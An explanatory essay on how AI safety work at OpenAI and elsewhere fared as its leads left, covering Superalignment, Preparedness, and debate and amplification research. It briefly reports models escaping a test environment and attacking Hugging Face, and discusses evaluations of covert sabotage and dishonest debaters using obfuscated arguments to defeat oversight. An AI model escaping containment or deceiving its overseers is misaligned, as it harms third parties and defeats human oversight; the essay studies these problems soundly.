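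Jan Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said that over the previous few months his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and its research had become harder and harder to do. Sutskever made no such complaint. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his farewell post, in which he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

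News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out the same Friday. The company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them to other parts of the organization.

OpenAI named John Schulman, another co-founder, as the new scientific lead for its alignment work, NE Herald reported. When the resignations were first announced, the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* interpreted this to mean that Schulman would lead Superalignment. By the end of the week, that team no longer existed. Schulman was now responsible for alignment, but the people who had been working on it full-time were moving to other groups.

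Schulman had left OpenAI for Anthropic by August, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on research. He said he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment work, and that its leaders had been very committed to investing in it. A departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, but Schulman did not have to mention OpenAI's support, and his statement is the best public evidence in the company's favor.

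His succession is still weak evidence of how much the agenda had depended on its first leads, because he stayed less than three months and did not inherit the old team.

### Where the people and the research went

Before May, OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both co-written the weak-to-strong paper. It had moved Izmailov off the team before he left. More people left over the summer, and Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among those who had gone by late August. Including Sutskever and Leike, seven of the paper's twelve authors had left little more than eight months after it came out.

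Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024, told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people there who had been working on the long-term safety of very capable AI remained. These are one critic's estimates, and they cover more than Superalignment. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. This claim is more convincing because he had lost trust in the company.

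Some of the team's research came out after the break-up. In June 2024 OpenAI published papers on a method for picking out concepts inside GPT-4, part of the team's interpretability work, and on a model trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code, part of its work on scalable oversight. Both papers list Leike as an author, so he and his colleagues must have done at least part of the work before the team broke up. Papers like these can keep coming out for months after a team has gone, so they don't show that anyone at OpenAI was starting new projects of the same kind.

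Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which made up a large part of the original Superalignment plan. Much of the agenda therefore continued at a competitor under one of its former leads. It narrowed at OpenAI, where no team was responsible for the whole plan anymore.

Weak-to-strong generalization was also easy for outsiders to take up. Burns and colleagues had pointed out that researchers can study it with any pair of weaker and stronger models and without paying human labellers. OpenAI released the code with *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its summary of the paper, and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on superhuman alignment. By 2025 researchers were working out the theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*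 (2025) derives limits on how well a student can do, which depend partly on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. The student can also do worse if it trains too long on the weak labels, an effect Burns and colleagues had seen in their experiments.

The team's more compute-intensive ideas are harder to trace. If they needed more chips than even OpenAI's own alignment team could get, a university group with a grant could not have taken them over. Only a few companies could have, and a researcher who wanted to revive the ideas would have needed influence inside one of them.

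### Lost leads or lost support

Some people took the resignations as proof that OpenAI had abandoned the work. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that OpenAI was probably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI to work, because it had enormous resources and the most capable models to study. He thought such people would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting safety research. He rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary and its leads were trying to stay relevant, because both men could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

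Salib is probably right that the leads weren't clinging to an obsolete project, but his main argument is weaker. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving, so he could keep working with leading models and only had to think he would get better support there. Sutskever had helped fire a chief executive who then returned, so he would have found it hard to go back to his old job however many chips the team had.

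The decision to dissolve the team is better evidence. OpenAI still had about 25 people who knew the work and a co-founder, Schulman, who was willing to lead alignment. If management had wanted a separate superintelligence team, it could have put him in charge of this one and waited to see how he did. Instead, it reassigned the staff within days. Management may have believed that the researchers would be more useful closer to the models under development, as Altman and Brockman's reply suggests, but that would still be a change of strategy rather than a collapse caused by the leads' departure.

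So the withdrawal of support probably did more to end Superalignment than the loss of anyone's judgement or tacit knowledge. Leike had run the research without Sutskever for months, and nobody has claimed that the remaining staff didn't know how to continue. However, the support may have depended on Sutskever. If the five sources are right, the team got less computing power because it had lost him, and the shortage then helped drive Leike out. If the lone dissenter is right, OpenAI had never supported the work as generously as it promised, and Sutskever's quarrel with Altman only made things worse.

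Having two leads helped, because Leike could run the team and keep the research going in Sutskever's absence after November 2023. But nobody else on the team could argue for resources as Sutskever could.

Their reasons for leaving were also connected, though this was not a joint walkout. Sutskever had tried to remove Altman, and Leike had come to disagree with the same leadership about what the company should do. The team would have been safer with a second lead who was on good terms with management and could get computing time without Sutskever. Schulman said he was on good terms with management, but OpenAI put him in charge of alignment only after both leads had resigned, and then broke up the team.

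## OpenAI's safety teams under successive heads, 2024 to 2026

Superalignment was one of several safety teams at OpenAI. Between July 2024 and July 2026, five heads of three other teams left or moved to different work. OpenAI still tests its most capable models for catastrophic risks, under written rules it first published before any of the five left those roles.

Safety Systems works on the safety of the models OpenAI releases. Preparedness assesses whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. AGI Readiness was Miles Brundage's team. He was the company's senior adviser on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

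Most of the 2024 and 2025 dates below come from Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. The main sources for July 2026 are Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which both summarize a Wired report. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* covers the newest head of Preparedness.

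| Team | Head | In post | Why the post changed hands | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | 2023 to July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning | Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan ran daily operations |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | To October 2024 | He resigned | OpenAI disbanded the team and absorbed it into other departments |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | To November 2024 | She left, and later joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab | Heidecke took over |
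| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | He moved to healthcare applications of AI | OpenAI spread the work over several teams |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | He left as OpenAI merged safety with research | Jain took over as interim head |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | From early 2026 | Not known | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied |
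| Safety Systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026 | – | She reports to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety |

### Why the heads left

Judging by the public accounts, the five did not all leave over the same dispute. Candela wrote that he had drifted away from hands-on work since becoming a manager in 2009 and wanted to build things again, so he became an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Heidecke left after OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams, so his departure was probably not the reason for the merger.

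Madry's removal is the most troubling case. OpenAI did not announce it, and it came days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman with concerns about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, the Preparedness team lost standing within OpenAI in July 2024, much as Superalignment had when Ilya Sutskever stopped working. But this is one anonymous person's judgement, and the Preparedness team continued its work.

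The successors often knew the work already. Heidecke had been at OpenAI since 2021, and Jain had led safety teams there before she became interim head. Candela, according to a company spokesperson, was closely involved in revising the team's written rules, so at least some of what he had learned went into a document that others could use.

AGI Readiness did not get a new head, and it is the only one of the three teams that clearly ended. OpenAI's own rules required Preparedness's work for every major model, whereas advice on whether a company is ready for AGI has no such deadline. The AGI Readiness staff moved to other departments and may have continued some of their work there.

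### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's written rules are in its Preparedness Framework. AGORA, an archive of AI rules, dates the first version to 18 December 2023 in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. That version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* assigned the Preparedness team specific duties, such as managing safety drills and helping to arrange outside audits. It also created a Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, to advise management and the board.

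OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework now has two thresholds for each dangerous ability. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An advisory group recommends which safeguards to require, management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

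In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology. Candela had left his post about three months earlier, and the company didn't fill it until early 2026. OpenAI says the Framework still guided its response, which included stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September after more evaluations, concluded that it was, making Astra the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

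Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. By then Madry, Candela, Weng and Heidecke had all left their safety posts. OpenAI kept following the thresholds and the duties attached to them after the people who first applied them had left, even when this caused delays.

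The document may not deserve all the credit. In July OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave the incident as one of two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. It is hard to know how strictly a company with no recent scandal would have applied the same document.

Written rules can also change. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy overall that the company had updated the framework, but he accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after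 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company began another rewrite in August 2026 and was adding new monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20%.

The law may make some of the rules harder for a new head of safety to drop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, is meant to satisfy California's transparency law for advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

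### Judgement and the authority to object

Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the two weeks between the "may meet" and "meets" judgments on Astra, people at OpenAI had to choose which further tests to run and when they had enough evidence. The Framework sets out what follows from that decision, but reading it doesn't give a newcomer the experience needed to decide well.

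OpenAI gave much of this judgement to the Safety Advisory Group. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had chaired the group for two months and effectively ran all the governance work, including deciding which safeguards were necessary. The chair rotates, with one-year terms meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives".

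Limiting the chair to a one-year term is a sensible precaution against key-person dependence, because after a few terms several people know how to do the job. But a chair who serves for a year has little time to earn the standing to tell senior managers that their next model isn't ready, and the managers can reject the group's advice anyway. The revised Framework also didn't name the group's members, so outsiders would find it hard to notice if its most persistent objector left.

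Turnover also affected the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024. Obsolete lists five staff among its original members. By April 2025, only Matt Knight, the head of security, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs. Madry, Weng and John Schulman, who between them had led Preparedness, Safety Systems and alignment, had left the company or changed roles. The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, continued to oversee the procedure without the members who knew most about running the safety teams.

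### The dispute of August 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She already led alignment as a vice president of research, and OpenAI widened her title to include safety. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), work on biology and cybersecurity had gone to senior staff in separate teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team the next day. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had strong research leads for cybersecurity,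 for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

Despite the denial, the Financial Times's and OpenAI's accounts agree that the work continues and that different senior people are responsible for different subjects. OpenAI's account adds that these subject leads all have the same boss. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the division of responsibility is not in dispute and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

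The remaining dispute is whether three leads who report to the head of safety make up a team. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described Preparedness as a team of its own, alongside its safety and alignment research teams. Two months later its spokesperson said that several teams shared the work, and in early 2026 the company hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to head Preparedness. So if OpenAI did break up the team in July 2026, it had already done something similar in 2025, and the evaluations had continued.

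Scandinaro's position would help settle the question. In July, Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness. The company's August statement, as The Next Web quoted it, named only Jain. "Disbanded" was the wrong word if Scandinaro still had his own staff and decided what they worked on. Otherwise, OpenAI had kept the team's name and work but dropped the job of directing it.

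### Safety inside research

Mark Chen argued for the merger in his memo, writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. In a statement to Wired, he said that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about them.

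The Framework supports him on this point. A team that first sees a model shortly before release can delay the release or ask for extra filters, but the Critical threshold requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Somebody therefore has to test the model during training, which is much easier for people who work with the researchers training it.

Employees had not always had a clear view of safety work when the teams were separate, either. Another former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it, because safety procedures had been "very siloed".

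Constantin objects that under the new arrangement no single team has the whole picture. Suppose a model is somewhat better than expected at both hacking and improving AI systems. The lead for each subject might reasonably report a modest change, while a team looking at both would ask what the model could do with the two abilities together. OpenAI could answer that Jain sees both reports, but she would need time to study them, and she also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

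The merger also puts research and safety under one vice president. When a test result could delay a launch, Glaese may have to choose between two parts of her own organization, and she could settle the matter before her superiors hear of it. A separate head of safety would be more likely to take the disagreement to the chief executive, but would also be easier to ignore, as the former employee's remark about Madry suggests.

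I think the merger makes sense for finding problems early, but it makes independent objection depend more on the advisory group, which can only make recommendations, and the board committee, which has lost most of its original safety staff.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the reports for 12 launches over three and a half years. He resigned around the end of September 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. Heidecke and then Jain led Safety Systems, though some coverage described Robinson as its leader.

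Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. In passages quoted by the Indian newspaper Mint, he wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and that its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he took nuclear power plants as his example. He also wanted new science to show, before anyone built more capable models, that they would behave safely when nobody was watching.

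OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The delays to Astra partly support this.

Robinson had a departure to justify, but he had voiced a milder version of the same doubt the previous month, in a social media post that Mint also quotes. He said that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day but that he didn't know whether it was changing fast enough. In his memo, Mark Chen agrees with Robinson about the pace, but they disagree about whether closer integration is an adequate response.

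Robinson's complaint matters here because he wrote the reports that the procedure produces. A company can keep publishing a report with every launch while the people who write it have less and less time to investigate. An experienced author didn't guarantee a report, either. In April 2025, while Robinson was still at OpenAI, the company released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

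### Madry's return and the outside assessors

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced on 19 October that he was coming back. According to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), Pachocki had asked him to come back to work on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy, and said that he valued Madry's judgement. Although Madry wasn't returning to his old job at Preparedness, the request suggests that OpenAI's leaders still thought they needed a particular person's judgement, even after nearly three years of having written procedures.

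On 16 November the company also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff don't report to any of its managers. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

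The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. For example, Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Even so, an outside assessor can object without risking a career at OpenAI, and its published reports will remain available after the next change of head. But four months is a short time to learn how a company works, and even Candela had only about eight.

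## Debate and amplification after their authors left OpenAI

In 2018, OpenAI researchers published papers on debate and amplification, two methods for scalable oversight, which was part of Superalignment's plan in 2023. The four researchers who wrote them had all left the company by the spring of 2021. Researchers elsewhere later took up debate again, while Ought, a non-profit that studied how to split up hard questions, moved most of its staff into a software company.

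### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in which two AI models each answer the same question before a human judge. The models take turns making short statements, then the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers would train the models by having them play each other repeatedly, as they do with Go programs.

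Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge hadn't thought about passports and never had to compare beaches or prices. If both models play well, each has chosen its best line of argument, so one short exchange is good evidence of how the other possible exchanges would have gone. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to settle.

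Their mathematical argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Replace the judge with a fast but limited program, H. On its own, H can answer only the questions in a class called P. If one model supplies evidence x and H checks it, they can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If a second model can reply with y, the first wins only when it has a statement that survives every possible reply:

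∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, H can judge any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in games such as Go when the number of moves is limited.

For example, a judge who can only add and test whether a single number is prime can use a debate to check a count of the primes below a million. Alice gives a total for the whole range and one for each half. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

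Language models in 2018 were too poor at conversation to test debate with real arguments, so Irving and colleagues used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the agents couldn't lie about a pixel and the judge was a program, so the experiment didn't test how people cope with misleading sentences.

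### Amplification

Amplification starts with a question too big for one person. Suppose an engineer has to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. She asks several copies of an AI model narrower questions, such as what could go wrong with the power supply, and combines their answers instead of reading the whole document. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer on its own. The new model is a slightly better assistant, so she can answer slightly harder questions in the next round, and the developers train on those answers too.

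Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the same process on the podcast AXRP (2021). The first model imitates a person doing small tasks, and the second imitates a person who can hand small tasks to the first. Repeating this gives a model that should act like a large tree of helpers. The main difference from debate is that a separate copy of the model answers each smaller question and, unlike a debater, has no stake in the final answer.

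Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five puzzles in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In one, a rule maps each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the model has to work out where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. The problem is easier when split in two, by first finding where the number is halfway through and then continuing from there.

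The model learned these puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. However, a hand-written program did all the splitting. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this left open whether people can split up the messy questions they care about.

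### The human debates at OpenAI

In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, another OpenAI researcher, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate and amplification now needed experiments with people. They suspected that debate would magnify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A careful judge might reach conclusions she could not have reached alone, while a biased one might reward whichever debater flattered her bias, so the method might fail with any judge below some threshold of ability. Researchers could have people play the debaters and so test this without waiting for better models. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, which had the same title, Irving and Askell added that the company was starting this research and wanted to hire full-time social scientists.

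The most important result was a set of debates that Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people argued about difficult physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. In a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Irving told Tom Reed that he had hired Barnes into the company.

Irving left for DeepMind at some point after the 2019 paper and led the Scalable Alignment Team there. The debate project continued. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Paul Christiano list themselves as the project's researchers and thank Irving for comments on drafts. OpenAI had apparently managed an informal handover, which was easier because Christiano had co-written the original paper and already led the company's alignment research.

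The project went well for a while. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, so Barnes and Christiano made both sides commit to explicit claims and pursue one objection at a time. When dishonest debaters used vague words and later changed what they meant, the two added a form of cross-examination. In a debate between AI models, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was being challenged, so a debater that kept changing its meaning would contradict itself.

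### Obfuscated arguments

They could not fix the next problem. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error in it, and neither debater would know where the error was.

Barnes and Christiano give an example using RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians can prove has smaller factors, though nobody has found them. A debater who denies that it has smaller factors could claim that it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. She can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her own correct proof.

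This trick probably wouldn't fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. But on every physics problem they had been studying, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build a false argument that looked just like an honest one. To build one, a debater picks a plausible claim that would support her answer. The claim should be probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. She then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has many false claims to build on.

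In the prime-counting game, Bob can always tell which half Alice has miscounted, because the mathematics assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a real model, with limited computing power, may reach an answer by a short computation of its own but be unable to write out the version a person could check, because that version is far too long.

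Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. The experiments then showed that people arguing in ordinary language could often create the problem deliberately. Barnes and Christiano expected amplification to have the same problem, since both methods involve accepting a large argument after someone has looked at small parts of it. They concluded that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be a better way forward than more human debates.

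### Christiano's departure

Several other people left OpenAI around this time. According to the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Askell was among those who had reportedly followed Amodei out, and Jan Leike would lead alignment. Buck Shlegeris had left before the amplification paper appeared.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. On 27 April that year, he announced that he was now working full-time at the Alignment Research Center, a new non-profit (Christiano, 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). He told TIME that his natural strength was theory, and that he had spent four years on experiments largely because hardly anyone was doing them for alignment yet.

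Christiano's view of amplification had also changed before he left. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held that same week, he listed the work he was proudest of, including a line of theory that ended with "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and led to his next project. He was still hopeful about technical solutions, and gave even odds that someone could develop a method that looks on paper as if it should simply work.

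He returned to OpenAI in September 2026 in an oversight role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of the company and its non-profit, and would sit on the safety and security committee.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought studied whether people can split up real problems, a question the amplification experiments had left open. It called the idea factored cognition. Ought ended its experiments on using the approach to evaluate answers at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and later became a research assistant for reviewing scientific papers.

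A lack of funding doesn't explain the change. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333 in January 2020, just after the experiments ended, to support research on factored cognition. There is also no sign that anyone's resignation caused the change.

Ought presented Elicit as a working version of factored cognition rather than a retreat from it, because the software supervises the steps of reasoning as well as the result. In September 2023, Ought made Elicit a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its own staff to the new company (Ought, 2023). Christiano was one of three independent directors who approved the sale.

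Elicit may well have kept the idea in use, and a product can fund engineers that a research grant can't. But a company has to build what its customers want, and Elicit's customers want help with scientific papers. They have little reason to pay for a test of whether question-splitting could keep a very capable AI honest. When a forum user asked whether anyone besides Elicit was still researching the idea, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, named two people interested in working on it, Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI, and mentioned some related machine-learning research. Factored cognition had narrowed a great deal as an alignment research programme, even though its lead had not left.

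### Where debate resumed

By 2022, other people were publishing on debate and closely related methods. Parrish and colleagues tested whether debates of one or two turns helped judges answer questions about a text. William Saunders, who had built the website for Barnes and Christiano's experiments, was first author on a paper about models that criticise their own answers.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer debates in which people quoted evidence from a text and the judge, who had only limited access to it, could join the discussion. It also changed the 2018 rules. The researchers told each debater which answer to defend, and judges didn't have to vote against anyone caught lying. Judges gave a probability for each answer instead of naming a winner, so they could express uncertainty when an argument confused them. Debate can be useful even when it leaves some questions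 unanswered, if judges are seldom confidently wrong.

Bowman's group chose debate between AI models, with a human moderator, as its main approach to oversight. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he credits a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to make the agenda coherent, and describes the agenda as a fork of older ideas from Irving, Christiano, Amodei, Askell, Barnes and others. The published papers were evidently enough for a new group to start from.

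According to his essay *Reflections on AISI*, Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in April 2024. He thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, but has since decided that he was wrong about how much useful research people can do outside the big companies. By the end of his time at AISI, only about a fifth of his technical advising was on alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's other research teams.

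AISI still produced new theory about debate, including a paper on recursive debates, in which the debaters keep breaking a problem into simpler ones until a person can judge a single piece. The researchers designed new rules to stop a dishonest debater from giving an honest one an impossible search task, and proved that the rules work under certain assumptions. In 2026, however, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

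By then Irving had left the institute, because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI's Alignment Team are among the founders of Resolution, his new non-profit in Berkeley, and more of the team's researchers are joining them. His reason for leaving was personal, so his departure would have been a fairly clean test of how far the work depended on him if he had left alone. If the institute now publishes little on debate in the next few years, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing Irving from that of losing the people most likely to succeed him.

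Besides debate, Resolution is pursuing other approaches, including a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. Its founders say they know of no single approach that is very likely to work.

### What judges do with a debate

The best recent test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). It compared the answers judges favoured before a debate with those they chose after it. In a control condition called consultancy, the judge heard a single expert argue for one answer.

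| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People voting in groups, with some votes weighted more heavily | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, consultancy | – | No significant gain |
| Groups of weaker AI models, every voting method tried | – | No significant gain |

If the method made no difference, each of the two human gains would occur by chance less than 3% of the time (p = .028). This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence, and individual judges still got more than 40% of questions wrong.

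The result for AI judges matters because Irving and colleagues planned to have a model judge most debates. They knew that people would not have time to judge them all, so they wanted to train a model to predict human verdicts. A model trained for that job might do better than the ones in this experiment, but if weaker models learn nothing from a debate, developers can't simply substitute them for people.

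*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of weak judges, though it used debate for a different purpose, to produce rewards for training. Judges saw a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and their verdicts served as the rewards. The paper also describes a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025). Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between the overseer and the system it was checking, but all four games worked less well as that system became stronger.

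Irving and Askell's earlier worry about biased judges also proved justified. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could give one side an advantage in debates where the researchers already knew the right answer, and concluded that judges' biases undermine the method.

### Why the work slowed

The public gap in debate research was probably not much more than a year. Barnes and Christiano did their experiments between the 2019 paper and Christiano's departure, and other people's papers came out in 2022. The bigger change was in who did the work, as neither Parrish nor Saunders had written either of the 2018 papers.

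The debate experiments at OpenAI continued after Irving moved to DeepMind. He thinks researchers at AI companies often overestimate how much an agenda needs them, because the company would do some of the work without them. The debate work partly supports this view, since he had already hired someone who could run the experiments and a co-author was there to work with her.

Christiano would probably have stopped running human debates even if he had stayed at OpenAI. He and Barnes had already reported that they were stuck and that more debates of the same kind were not the best next step, and he wanted to go back to theory. His departure looks more damaging than it probably was because it came so close to the end of the human debates.

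The obfuscated-arguments problem best explains why the original line of work stopped. It can't explain why other people took so long to try something different, because they still had no solution when they started again. The 2023 experiment required less of the judges, and someone at OpenAI could have made the same change in 2021. The departures of Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Askell may have contributed to this delay, because they were among the people best placed to see that a weaker version of debate was still worth having.

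Weak models explain a different part of the delay. They are why the first experiment used pixels and why debates between AI models had to wait. Even in June 2026, Irving said that models' accuracy breaks down after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours. But weak models did not prevent debates between people, which is why the 2019 call for social scientists proposed them.

Debate may also have benefited from losing its leads. Asked in 2021 how his research might turn out to have done harm, Christiano first answered that he might have crowded out people who would have done a better job. He added that by claiming an idea, he might have made it harder for others to get credit for it, even if they would have developed it further. None of the later researchers has said they were waiting for him to move on, but several groups were working on debate within a few years of his leaving.

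## Interpretability programmes that moved with their leads

Two interpretability programmes moved with their leads, whereas debate research continued under new people after the people who started it left. Chris Olah took his study of "circuits" from OpenAI to Anthropic in about 2021, and Lee Sharkey and two colleagues took a method called parameter decomposition from Apollo Research to Goodfire in 2025. The journal Distill, which Olah co-founded, stopped publishing in 2021 while he was still one of its editors.

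Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ideally, they would learn enough to predict what the network will do in untested situations.

### Circuits at OpenAI and Anthropic

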